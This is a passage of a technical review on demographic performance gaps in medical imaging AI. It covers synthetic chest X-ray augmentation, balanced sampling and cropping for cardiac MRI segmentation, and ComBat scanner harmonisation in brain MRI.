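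The AUROC gaps show no consistent pattern. Processing made a trait harder to predict in eight comparisons across the chest X-ray experiments of Wang, Sutariya and Solomon and their colleagues. The AUROC gap fell in four of these and rose in the other four, and no change was much larger than 0.01.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured separately whether models encode race and whether they use it. They used six pretrained models to extract features from MIMIC-CXR images, then fitted simple classifiers to predict ten findings from those features. The features distinguished Black from white patients with an average AUROC of 0.83. The researchers then subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from race, and refitted the classifiers. The AUROC for the findings fell by 0.0015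 on average, so the classifiers had relied very little on that part.

The race gap barely changed either, going from 0.071 to 0.070. Each race group's average AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.767, but the gap was measured between the highest and lowest groups separately for each finding and model, so some of it may have been noise. Hiding race can't remove a gap that comes from small samples. In a limited check with Stanford data, removing race also had almost no effect on performance, and the race gap remained.

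The subtraction left much of the information about race in place. A more flexible network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.91, so a disease model that Kim and colleagues had retrained in full might have used that information. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) also found that flexible networks recovered demographic information that linear ones missed. For collapsed lung tissue in CheXpert, it found small gaps between groups in models whose features still strongly revealed patients' demographics.

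*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a more direct approach, which is to measure both how strongly a model encodes a demographic attribute and how much its performance differs between groups, then check whether the two are correlated. If the performance gap does not change with the encoding, distorting or cropping the images to hide race is unlikely to help. A correlation found at the training hospital might not hold at others, a question that *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examines.

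## Adding synthetic chest X-rays of under-represented groups

Repeating a group's few X-rays in the training data adds no new patients, and collecting more is often slow or impossible. A developer can instead train a generator, a network that produces artificial X-rays, and use it to make more images of that group. Unlike most of the interventions described so far, this one has been tested for performance gaps between groups at several other hospitals.

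### From a prompt to an X-ray

The generators in this research are diffusion models. During training, the computer adds random noise ε to a real X-ray. A network then predicts the noise from the noisy image xₜ, the step t (which sets the amount of noise) and a description c of the image. Training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To produce a new X-ray, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps, until it reaches an image that fits the description.

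Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, built a generator called RoentGen-v2. Its description is a line of text giving the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the summary of a radiologist's report. To make the image follow this prompt more closely, the software also runs the network with an empty prompt, ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

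ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅)].

At s = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect, and RoentGen-v2 uses s = 4. A high s produces clearer examples of what the prompt describes, but fewer unusual ones.

The disease label of a synthetic image comes from the prompt, so the label is wrong if the image doesn't show the disease. Moroianu and colleagues checked the labels with a classifier trained on real X-rays. Its average AUROC for five findings was 0.81 on synthetic images and 0.88 on real ones.

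A developer can train a disease model on synthetic images alone, on a mix of synthetic and real images, or on synthetic images first and then real images only. The last approach is called synthetic pretraining.

### A smaller sex gap at a second hospital

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained their chest X-ray generator on 201,055 images from CheXpert. One diffusion model generated each X-ray at 64 × 64 pixels, and a second enlarged it to 224 × 224. They then trained models to detect five findings and tested them on other CheXpert images and on 17,723 images from ChestX-ray14. Training on synthetic images alone gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than any of the mixtures of real and synthetic images they tried.

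On ChestX-ray14, the average AUROC rose by a relative 5.2%, and the AUROC for an enlarged heart rose by 21.1%. The AUROC gap between women and men fell by 0.031, or 44.6%, which implies a fall from about 0.07 to 0.04. This gap was measured on real images from another hospital. Changing the threshold could not have produced the improvement.

The prompts for these X-rays specified only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex, so a better balance between the sexes is unlikely to explain the gains. Ktena and colleagues suggest that synthetic images make a model rely less on shortcuts, but their evidence for this comes from photographs of skin.

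Within CheXpert, the average AUROC rose by less, and the AUROC gap between race groups fell by 31.7%. The race result is hard to interpret because the test data had 15 race labels, including "patient refused" with 31 people and "American Indian or Alaska native" with 30. If each label counted as a group, chance alone would produce a wide gap between the best and worst groups. ChestX-ray14 doesn't record race, so the study could not test the race gap externally, and the paper doesn't report age gaps for X-rays.

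### RoentGen-v2 and the order of training

Moroianu and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public generator of ordinary pictures, on 66,760 back-to-front chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They then turned each radiology report into eight prompts, one for every combination of two sexes and four race groups, with an age within five years of the real patient's. Three classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age, and the researchers retried failed prompts up to three times. This produced 565,154 synthetic images.

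Every report appears with all eight combinations, so each disease is about equally common in every sex and race group before the check. This balances group and label jointly, as described earlier, but without dropping or repeating real images. Age remains linked to disease because the requested ages stay close to the real ones.

The researchers trained DenseNet-121 models on real images, synthetic images, a mixture of both, or synthetic images followed by real ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the findings available in each dataset.

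| Test images | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Synthetic pretraining gave the highest AUROC everywhere, although on CheXpert it hardly differed from mixing. The model pretrained on synthetic images started from random weights, while the others started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs.

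After pretraining on synthetic images, a model needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match the model trained on all the real images. But the generator had been trained on the full Boston training set. To benefit, a hospital with 10,000 images would need a generator that someone else had trained on more images, such as RoentGen-v2, which is publicly available.

The next table shows the gaps between the best and worst groups, before and after synthetic pretraining. Each group combines sex with either age or race, such as men aged 40 to 60 or Black women.

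| Groups | Test images | Underdiagnosis gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and race | MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.260 → 0.210 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| Sex and race | CheXpert | 0.123 → 0.099 | 0.051 → 0.038 |
| Sex and age | MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.614 → 0.519 | 0.110 → 0.104 |
| Sex and age | CheXpert | 0.434 → 0.346 | 0.114 → 0.085 |
| Sex and age | ChestX-ray14 | 0.349 → 0.269 | 0.210 → 0.168 |
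| Sex and age | PadChest | 0.603 → 0.490 | 0.295 → 0.315 |

The underdiagnosis gap shrank in all six comparisons, by an average of 19.3%. Four of the comparisons used real images from other hospitals, which is unusually broad external evidence for a method that changes the data. But the remaining gaps are very large. On PadChest, the share of sick patients called healthy differs by 49 percentage points between the best and worst groups.

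The evidence is stronger for age than for race. For groups defined by sex and age, the 95% intervals before and after pretraining don't overlap on CheXpert or PadChest. For groups defined by sex and race, the intervals overlap at both hospitals. The MIMIC-CXR test set has only 133 images of Asian men.

Part of the improvement could come from the decision threshold. Moroianu and colleagues chose a new threshold for every model and label, and a stricter one can narrow this gap by itself. But the AUROC gaps for sex and age also fell on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, so the threshold can't explain all of the improvement there.

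Both the generator and the external tests relied on back-to-front X-rays. The results therefore say little about portable X-rays.

### Whether the balance matters

RoentGen-v2's success doesn't prove that balancing the groups helped. A model might gain as much from half a million synthetic images with Boston's usual mix of patients, but the study didn't test this.

*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same question open. It presents ChexGen, an image generator trained on about 960,000 images from eight public datasets. A language model wrote descriptions for images that had only labels and patient details. The researchers then added generated X-rays of the smaller demographic groups to the real training images from MIMIC-CXR until each group was as large as the largest.

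| Groups | Gap in F1 score | F1 score of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.025 → 0.016 | 0.338 → 0.387 |
| Race | 0.029 → 0.012 | 0.321 → 0.394 |
| Age | 0.023 → 0.012 | 0.363 → 0.419 |

Ji and colleagues measured these gaps only on MIMIC-CXR. They also tested disease models on VinDr-CXR, where synthetic images raised the average AUROC from 0.708 to 0.734, but did not report results by group. The F1 score depends on the threshold and on how common each disease is, so a gap of two or three points is hard to interpret. Simply having more training images could also explain some of the benefit, since ChexGen images raised the average AUROC in a separate experiment that did not try to balance groups.

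*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, July 2026) did compare balanced with unbalanced synthetic images, but on chest CT. The researchers trained a generator on CT slices from patients with and without COVID-19, then produced 2,000 slices for each combination of two sexes, five age bands and two diagnoses. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

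| Training data | Real slices | Mean MCC over ten groups | MCC of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58,499 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 58,499 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 500 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then real | 585 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The last two rows use almost the same data, so most of the difference between them comes from the order of training. Pretraining on synthetic images with the same mix of patients as the real ones gave a mean MCC about 0.12 lower than pretraining on balanced synthetic images, and it never beat training on real images alone.

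The comparison with real images alone is less reliable. The generator had learned from another 62,829 real slices, so the full method used far more than 585 real slices. These experiments also appear to have used those 62,829 slices as the test set, according to the paper's description of its data splits. If so, the synthetic images could have given the disease model information about the test patients. Every method with synthetic images would share that advantage, so the comparisons of order and balance are more reliable. All the images came from one collection, and the study did not test the model at another hospital.

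### Hospitals the generator has never seen

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, object that a generator can't supply information it never had. They write the developer's goal as

L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base),

where Q is the population the model will serve, L_Q is the error on that population, and θ_aug and θ_base are the models trained with and without synthetic images. If the generator learned only from the developer's own images, nothing in its output reflects how Q differs from them. The extra images may stop the disease model from fitting accidents of a small training set. Kulynych and colleagues accept this benefit, but they cite studies in which it was at most modestly larger than that of simply repeating images. They expect dependable gains at a different site only when the generator brings relevant outside information, such as scans from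 other institutions or unlabelled images from the target site.

They cite the work of Ktena and colleagues as an example of outside information that helped. This is true of the experiments on skin photographs, where the generator was trained on unlabelled images from the external populations, but not of those on chest X-rays, where it was trained without any images from the external dataset, ChestX-ray14. RoentGen-v2 was likewise trained only on X-rays of Boston patients, and the disease models still improved at other hospitals. The generator therefore doesn't need images from a hospital to improve disease models there.

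The objection has more force for group gaps than for average performance. Suppose doctors at a second hospital refer older women later, so their disease is more advanced when they are scanned. A generator trained on Boston data can produce X-rays of older women with the disease, but that data contains no information about this local pattern. The synthetic X-rays may improve the disease model for everyone and still leave the gap unchanged or widen it. On PadChest, pretraining raised the AUROC in all eight sex and age groups, but more in the best group than in the worst.

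If a hospital can share unlabelled images, the obvious next step is to include them in the generator's training, which requires no labelling by a radiologist. None of the chest X-ray experiments above tested whether this narrows gaps between groups at the hospital that supplied the images. ChexGen was trained on images from many hospitals, but group gaps were measured only in Boston.

The hospital would also need labelled images to check whether the gap had shrunk. Kulynych and colleagues note that a site may have the hundreds of examples needed for testing even if it lacks the thousands needed for training. But a few hundred examples give only an imprecise comparison between groups. With 100 sick patients in each of two groups and an error rate of 20% in each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate. By comparison, RoentGen-v2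 narrowed the underdiagnosis gap for sex and race on CheXpert by 2.4 points. If a hospital has no labelled images, a developer can only extrapolate from results elsewhere.

### Drawing the smallest groups

An image generator has the fewest real examples of the groups that developers most need it to generate. RoentGen-v2 was trained on 2,452 real images of Asian patients and 45,102 of white patients. Its developers wrote equal numbers of prompts for each race group, but of the 58,558 prompts that failed every attempt, about 58,000 were for Asian patients. More than a third of the prompts for Asian patients failed, compared with fewer than 1 in 500 for any other group. As a result, Asian patients made up only 17% of a dataset that was meant to be balanced.

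The synthetic images that pass the quality check may be too typical of their demographic group. Classifiers recognised the requested sex in 100% of RoentGen-v2's images and the requested race in 98%. In real X-rays, they identified sex correctly 97% of the time and race 95% of the time. These figures are consistent with a warning, repeated by Kulynych and colleagues, that synthetic data can turn minority groups into "caricatures". The quality check adds to the problem by rejecting every image in which the classifier doesn't recognise the requested race. A disease model also has to work for real patients whose X-rays the classifier would misjudge.

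Ktena and colleagues describe worse failures, in which a generator may produce images of only one kind of patient from a group, or show the disease incorrectly, so that the disease model makes mistakes with high confidence. If this happens mostly in small groups, the synthetic images of those groups have the least accurate labels.

The shortage is greatest for combinations of traits. In MIMIC-CXR's back-to-front images, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have 47 to 92 training images from 26 to 48 patients. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator designed for these combinations. CompDiff takes age, sex and race out of the text prompt and encodes each one separately. It then generates the image using one signal for each trait and one for their combination. In principle,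 it can produce an X-ray of an Asian woman over 80 from what it has learned about Asian patients, women and people over 80.

To test this, they removed eight of the rarest combinations from the training data, and in a second experiment the next eight. For all 16 missing groups, the features of CompDiff's images were on average closer to those of the group's real X-rays than RoentGen-v2's were. Two radiologists, who did not know the source of each image, rated realism at 4.2 out of 5 for CompDiff's images, 2.4 for RoentGen-v2's and 4.9 for real X-rays. They judged the anatomy and the match with the report. A convincing image could still misrepresent how disease usually looks in a missing group.

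Ibrahim and colleagues also pretrained disease models on images from each generator and continued training on real ones, in 48 settings. They identified the group with the lowest AUROC under RoentGen-v2 and checked whether its AUROC was higher with CompDiff. Across MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, it was higher in 84% of comparisons for sex, 88% for race and 72% for age. Including CheXpert makes this partly an external test on real images, but the test compares one generator with another, so it doesn't show that CompDiff narrows the gap between groups compared with training on real images alone. A gain for the weakest group also doesn't narrow the gap if the other groups gain as much.

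### Synthetic images as a test set

Small groups also make gaps hard to measure, so several of these researchers generated synthetic test images too. Ji and colleagues evaluated one disease model on real and synthetic test sets with matching patients. The group results on the two sets correlated at 0.995 for sex, 0.930 for age and 0.831 for combinations of sex, race and age. A high correlation means the model tends to do well or badly on the same groups in both sets, but the size of a gap can still differ.

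CompDiff's test is more demanding because its reference was a large set of real X-rays that neither the generator nor the disease model had seen in training. In the nine rarest combinations, AUROC estimates from synthetic images were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.074 for a small real test set with 6 to 47 images per group. In the nine most common combinations, the real test set was more accurate, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for synthetic images. The CT study also found that synthetic images gave better estimates for small groups but worse ones for large groups, although its reference set included images used to train the generator.

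Error rates were harder to reproduce with synthetic images. In a separate comparison, the overall underdiagnosis rate measured on CompDiff's synthetic test set was off by 9.7 percentage points, which is larger than many of the race gaps an audit is meant to detect. Synthetic test images may therefore help a hospital decide which small groups to examine first, but the hospital still needs real images to measure how often the model misses disease in those groups.

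## Balancing, cropping and scanner correction in heart and brain MRI

Most of the experiments so far used chest X-rays. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a useful check on them because an MRI scan's grey values have no fixed unit and depend heavily on the scanner. Researchers have tried balancing and cropping on heart scans and have tested both at a second hospital. For brain scans, they have pooled data from many sites and developed statistical corrections for differences between scanners.

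### Grading the outline of a heart

Heart MRI models often perform segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each structure. The models in the studies below mark the blood inside the left ventricle, the muscle around it and the blood inside the right ventricle. Doctors use these segmentations to calculate the heart's volumes and pumping function, so a bad segmentation can lead to the wrong treatment.

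The usual measure of quality is the Dice score. If A is the set of pixels the model marks and B is the set an expert marks, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

A Dice score of 1 means perfect overlap and 0 means none. If two segmentations each mark 100 pixels and share 90 of them, the score is 0.90. The model assigns each pixel to the structure with the highest predicted probability, so there is no decision threshold for a hospital to choose. A moved threshold, which was a recurring doubt about the X-ray studies, therefore can't explain a narrower Dice gap.

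However, the same outlining error lowers the Dice score more for small structures. If a model draws a circle one pixel too small all the way round, the Dice score is 0.95 when the true radius is 20 pixels and 0.90 when it is 10. Groups whose hearts differ in size can therefore have different scores even if the model's outlines are off by the same distance.

### Balanced sampling in UK Biobank

*Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021) studied 5,903 people from UK Biobank, a large volunteer health study. About 80% were White. The researchers trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on 4,723 people and tested it on 590.

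They then tried two ways of balancing the data. The first put equal numbers from each racial group in every small batch of images used to train the network, which meant repeating images from the smaller groups. The second used only 87 people from each group, the size of the smallest one.

| Group | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | 87 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.935 | 0.909 | 0.793 |
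| Asian | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.804 |
| Black | 0.859 | 0.931 | 0.798 |
| Mixed | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| Chinese | 0.838 or 0.876 | 0.944 | 0.808 |
| Other | 0.857 | 0.935 | 0.807 |

(The paper gives two different baseline scores for Chinese participants.)

Balanced batches raised the Dice score for Black participants by 0.07 but lowered it by 0.026 for White participants, who became the group with the worst outlines, so the method partly reversed the gap. In contrast, Alloula and colleagues found that changing the racial mix of chest X-ray training data had almost no effect.

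Training on the small balanced set gave the narrowest gap and the worst scores for everyone. Puyol-Antón and colleagues took the narrowing as evidence that imbalance causes the gap. But the set was also only about a tenth of the usual size, and there was no unbalanced set of the same size for comparison. The balanced pretraining set of Lotfinia and colleagues also lacked such a comparison.

Their other evidence is that men and women, who were about equally common in the data, had nearly identical scores (0.870 and 0.871). Women's hearts are smaller on average, so this also suggests that heart size alone doesn't produce large gaps. The racial comparisons are less precise because the five smaller groups together supplied only about 120 of the test participants. All the test participants came from UK Biobank, so the study had no external test.

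### Where the scans reveal race

In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues tried to find out what differs between the groups. They matched 218 Black and 218 White UK Biobank participants by age and sex, then trained networks to predict race from different parts of the data. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
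|---|---|
| The whole image | 96% |
| The whole image with the heart blurred | 91% |
| Only the experts' outlines of the heart | 74% |
| The image cropped to the heart | 55% |

Most of the information about race therefore lay outside the heart. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network often highlighted fat under the skin or faint artefacts that appear when tissue interacts with the magnetic field.

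The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A cropped image still shows the heart's shape, so a network should be able to predict race from it about as well as from the outlines. The results may differ because the outlines also show where the heart sits in the picture, which cropping hides, or because a few hundred people were too few for the network to learn from the cropped images. So the 55% is weak evidence that the heart itself looks the same in both groups.

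Lee and colleagues could also predict race from the segmentation models' internal features with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy was the same whether the training set was all Black, all White or mixed, so balancing the data did not reduce how strongly the models encoded race. When they trained the models on cropped images, the Dice gap shrank but remained significant.

They then looked for other explanations, such as weight, blood pressure and smoking. Among Black participants, the year of the scan was the strongest predictor of the Dice score. A change in equipment or scanning practice could explain that, but they did not test this.

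### Cropping and oversampling at a second hospital

In a follow-up study, *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies. To make the problem severe, they trained on 4,221 White participants and only 15 Black participants.

Oversampling showed the network each Black participant about 280 times as often as a White one. Reweighting left the sampling frequency unchanged and multiplied the loss for Black participants by the same factor.

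A hospital has no expert outline to show where the heart is, so one network found the heart in the full image. The software then cropped the image around it, and a second network drew the final outline.

The researchers tested the models on other UK Biobank participants and on 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London. The table shows median Dice scores for White and Black people.

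| Method | UK Biobank, White / Black | St Thomas', White / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 / 0.846 | 0.886 / 0.879 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 / 0.891 | 0.885 / 0.872 |
| Reweighting | 0.891 / 0.831 | not reported |
| Cropping | 0.959 / 0.937 | 0.917 / 0.903 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 0.958 / 0.941 | 0.928 / 0.920 |

Within UK Biobank, oversampling almost closed the gap while lowering scores for White participants very little. Scores on new Black participants rose by 0.045, even though the network saw the same 15 people so often in training that it might have been expected to memorise them.

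Reweighting made the outlines worse for both groups, although in theory it gives Black participants the same total influence as oversampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network gave too little weight to White participants. Another likely reason is that only about one training scan in 280 came from a Black participant. Most batches would have contained no Black participants and changed the network very little, while the occasional batch that included one would have changed it a lot.

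Cropping improved the outlines for both groups and more than halved the gap, from 0.050 to 0.021. Adding oversampling reduced the gap further, to 0.016, but it was still significant. In a separate experiment with Asian and White participants, however, adding oversampling to cropping widened the gap from 0.022 to 0.063, because the score for Asian participants fell from 0.936 to 0.895. Oversampling without cropping had closed that gap.

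At St Thomas', the ordinary model had no significant gap, so the test can't show whether a fairness gain carries over. Oversampling had greatly helped Black participants in UK Biobank, but here it slightly lowered Black patients' score. Cropping still improved the outlines for both groups, so that benefit did transfer. The 84 patients were enough to detect a gap as large as the original 0.050, but the differences between methods (gaps of 0.007 to 0.014) are too small to interpret.

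The external test may also have left out the images where the gap is widest. The hospital doesn't routinely outline the heart muscle when the heart is contracted, so Lee and colleagues tested only images of the relaxed heart. In the 2021 study, the average gap between White and Black participants was 0.054 for the relaxed heart and 0.098 for the contracted heart. For the right ventricle in the contracted heart, it was 0.19.

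St Thomas' used a Siemens scanner, but the paper does not name the UK Biobank scanner. The St Thomas' test was therefore at another hospital, but not necessarily on a different kind of scanner.

### Careful training on brain scans from many sites

Brain researchers more often pool scans from many places. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, pooled data on Alzheimer's disease (1,596 people), schizophrenia (1,019) and autism (669). Their models used measurements that software had taken from the scans, mainly the volumes of 145 brain regions, rather than the scans themselves.

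A simple neural network had significant AUROC gaps between the sexes and between age groups for all three conditions. Its AUROC was higher in women for Alzheimer's disease and in men for schizophrenia. It did worse in people over 80 for Alzheimer's, over 35 for schizophrenia and under 20 for autism, although none of these was the smallest age group. For schizophrenia, it also had a gap between the sites that supplied the scans.

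The researchers then prepared the data more carefully by filling in missing values with the median, recording which values had been missing, and reshaping skewed measurements to follow a standard distribution. They also tuned the models by trying many settings and keeping the best, and combined several types of model into an ensemble.

| Condition | AUROC, simple network | AUROC, ensemble | Significant gaps, simple network | Significant gaps, ensemble |
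|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.924 | 0.935 | Sex, age | None |
| Schizophrenia | 0.806 | 0.811 | Sex, age, site | None |
| Autism | 0.572 | 0.631 | Sex, age | None |

An experiment on Alzheimer's disease, in the supplement to the study's 2022 preprint, separated the effects of the two main changes, careful data preparation and tuning. Tuning without careful preparation left the sex and age gaps in place. Careful preparation with a tenth of the tuning time removed the significant gaps, but the AUROC was only 0.896. Preparation therefore seems to have narrowed the gaps, while tuning made the model more accurate. Most of the missing values were in clinical and genetic records, so for models that used only brain measurements, reshaping the skewed values was probably the step that narrowed the gaps.

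"No significant gap" is a weak result here because the researchers compared groups using only five AUROC values each, one from each test set, and required p < 0.01. Only a large difference would count as significant. When they gave the neural network the same careful preparation and tuning, the sex gap for Alzheimer's disease was no longer significant (p = 0.086). But Cohen's f, which measures the difference relative to the variation between test sets, fell only from 1.13 to 0.69, still above the 0.4 conventionally considered large. For schizophrenia, the gap between sites remained significant and the network's AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.762.

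The study provides little evidence about race. The simple network had no significant race gap to narrow for Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, and the researchers did not test race for autism. Only about 24 people in the Alzheimer's data were Asian, or roughly five in each test set. The autism models also performed close to chance, which leaves little room for a gap between groups.

The study also did not compare scanners. Each test set came from the same sites as the training data, so the results do not show what would happen at a new site. Responding to critics in *Reply to Holm et al.* (2023), Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos stressed that they claimed to have reduced bias, not eliminated it, and only for these three conditions.

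Balancing the training data was not enough to close the accuracy gap in another kind of brain study, where models predict traits and behaviour from brain activity. *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (2022) reports that training only on African Americans made predictions for them more accurate than training on White Americans or on an equal mix, but still less accurate than predictions for White Americans. The scanning itself may be part of the reason. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes*, found that errors in such models were consistently related to head movement during the scan, head shape and sex.

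### How ComBat corrects for the scanner

Scanner harmonisation adjusts measurements so that results from different scanners become comparable. The standard method for brain MRI is ComBat, which biologists first used on gene data. In their review *Site effects how-to and when*, Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022) set out its model. For one measurement, such as the volume of a brain region, a person's value on a given scanner is

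Y = α + Xβ + γ + δε.

Here α is the overall average, X holds the person's covariates (such as age and sex), and β is the effect of those covariates. The scanner adds a shift γ and multiplies the remaining individual variation ε by a scale δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and computes a corrected value:

Y* = (Y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ.

Suppose the expected volume of a brain region for a woman of 70 is 3.5 cm³. Her scanner reads 0.2 cm³ too high and stretches individual differences by a factor of 1.25, so the expected reading for her age and sex on that scanner is 3.7 cm³. If it measures 3.2 cm³, she is 0.5 cm³ below that. Dividing by 1.25 gives a true difference of 0.4 cm³, so her corrected volume is 3.1 cm³.

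ComBat estimates γ and δ separately for each scanner and measurement. Estimates for a scanner with few scans would be unreliable, so ComBat pulls them towards that scanner's average over all measurements.

### How the correction can erase or create a group difference

The method can't easily separate differences between scanners from differences between the people scanned on them. Suppose a brain region really measures 10 in group A and 9 in group B, and the two scanners are identical. Scanner 1 scanned 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and scanner 2 scanned the reverse.

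| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, measured | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Group B, measured | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Group A, corrected | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Group B, corrected | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

The average is 9.8 on scanner 1 and 9.2 on scanner 2. Without group labels, ComBat treats this as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 9.5. This shrinks the difference between the groups from 1.0 to 0.64. If each group had its own scanner, the difference would disappear.

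Suppose group B's values are lower because more of its members have a disease that shrinks this region. The correction makes everyone on scanner 2 look healthier than they are, including most of group B. A model that uses the corrected values could then miss more disease in group B, even though the correction was meant to remove a technical difference.

The correction can also create a difference between groups. Say groups A and B both measure 10 and group C measures 7. Scanner 1 has equal numbers of people from A and C, so its average is 8.5. Scanner 2 has the same total number of people, all from B, so its average is 10. Moving both scanners to the overall average of 9.25 raises group A to 10.75 and lowers group B to 9.25, which creates a difference of 1.5 between them.

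The usual solution is to include the group as a covariate, so that ComBat estimates the scanner effect by comparing people from the same group. This preserves the average group difference in the first example, where both groups appear on both scanners, but can't help in the second, where groups A and B never share a scanner. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that including the group also leads to overconfidence, because later statistical tests don't account for the uncertainty in the estimated scanner effect. With the 80/20 split above and no true difference between the groups, their formula implies that a test at the 5% level would be significant about 12% of the time. Scanning more people would not solve this, because the error depends on how unevenly the groups are spread across scanners.

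Nygaard and colleagues replaced real data with random numbers, applied ComBat with the groups as a covariate, and found too many "significant" differences. When they reanalysed a published comparison of two drugs, 2,011 genes appeared to differ after ComBat, but only 11 did when they instead accounted for the measurement batch within the statistical test. Both examples use gene data. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* (2021) also found that false positives usually increase as the groups become more uneven.

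According to Bayer and colleagues, ComBat works best when biological influences on the measurements are spread equally across sites. Ideally, the ranges of covariates such as age also overlap between sites.

Researchers also differ in which covariates they protect. *Genetic and brain similarity independently predict childhood anthropometrics and neighborhood socioeconomic conditions* (2024) describes a correction across 28 scanners that preserved differences by race and ethnicity as well as age and sex. *Multimodal network alterations in diagnosis-age-defined early- and late-onset Alzheimer's disease* (2026) lists diagnosis, age and sex, but not race. If race is related to both the scanner and the brain measurements in the second study, ComBat will remove part of the relation between race and those measurements.

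Protecting diagnosis is a problem for diagnostic models because the correction formula then needs each person's diagnosis as a covariate, and a hospital doesn't yet know it for a new patient. Supplying the diagnosis for the test patients would also leak the answer into the data.

Some datasets are too uneven to correct. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (2025) did not use ComBat because its three makes of scanner supplied 595, 108 and 11 scans, and stable estimates need roughly 16 to 32 people per scanner. In other datasets, there may be nothing to correct. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods* (2022) used people who had been scanned on several machines and found no significant scanner effect in the uncorrected structural scans. Few studies have such volunteers, so most can't check this before applying a correction.

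### Group gaps across scanners in MRI, CT and mammography

None of the studies reviewed here tests whether a fairness gain on one scanner holds on another. Harmonisation studies mostly measure whether the scanner effect has gone and whether predictions improve. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026), for instance, compares images across 58 scanners but does not list gaps between demographic groups among its measures. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, come closer by testing how the number of people, their ages and missing covariates affect the correction, but they study the measurements rather than a diagnostic model's errors.

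Mammography studies report results by group but do not try to improve them. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) evaluates a product on 163,449 screening exams from Emory University in Atlanta, 1,368 of them with cancer. Performance was similar across demographic groups but lower for dense breasts (an AUROC of 0.90) and for cancers that appear as calcium deposits (0.80). *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports weaker results for Asian and Pacific Islander participants and for some younger age groups. It suggests adding more images from these groups but does not test whether that would help.

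Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, examined race and scanner separately. Their data show why it is difficult to examine the two together. One scanner model produced 88% of the 217,672 Emory mammograms they used, and the other five supplied only 663 images labelled suspicious or malignant. Asian patients had 345 such images across all six models. If these were spread over the scanners in the usual proportions, only about 31 would come from the five less common models. Their second dataset, from the Radiological Society of North America, doesn't record race.

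For CT, the closest evidence is the COVID-19 experiment with synthetic slices, which measured gaps by age and sex but used a single collection and did not compare scanners. A direct test in any of these fields would involve training a model with and without the intervention on scans from one make of scanner, then measuring both models' errors by group on scans from another make. Both sets of scans would need enough sick patients from each group.

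## Testing 3,456 chest X-ray models at other hospitals

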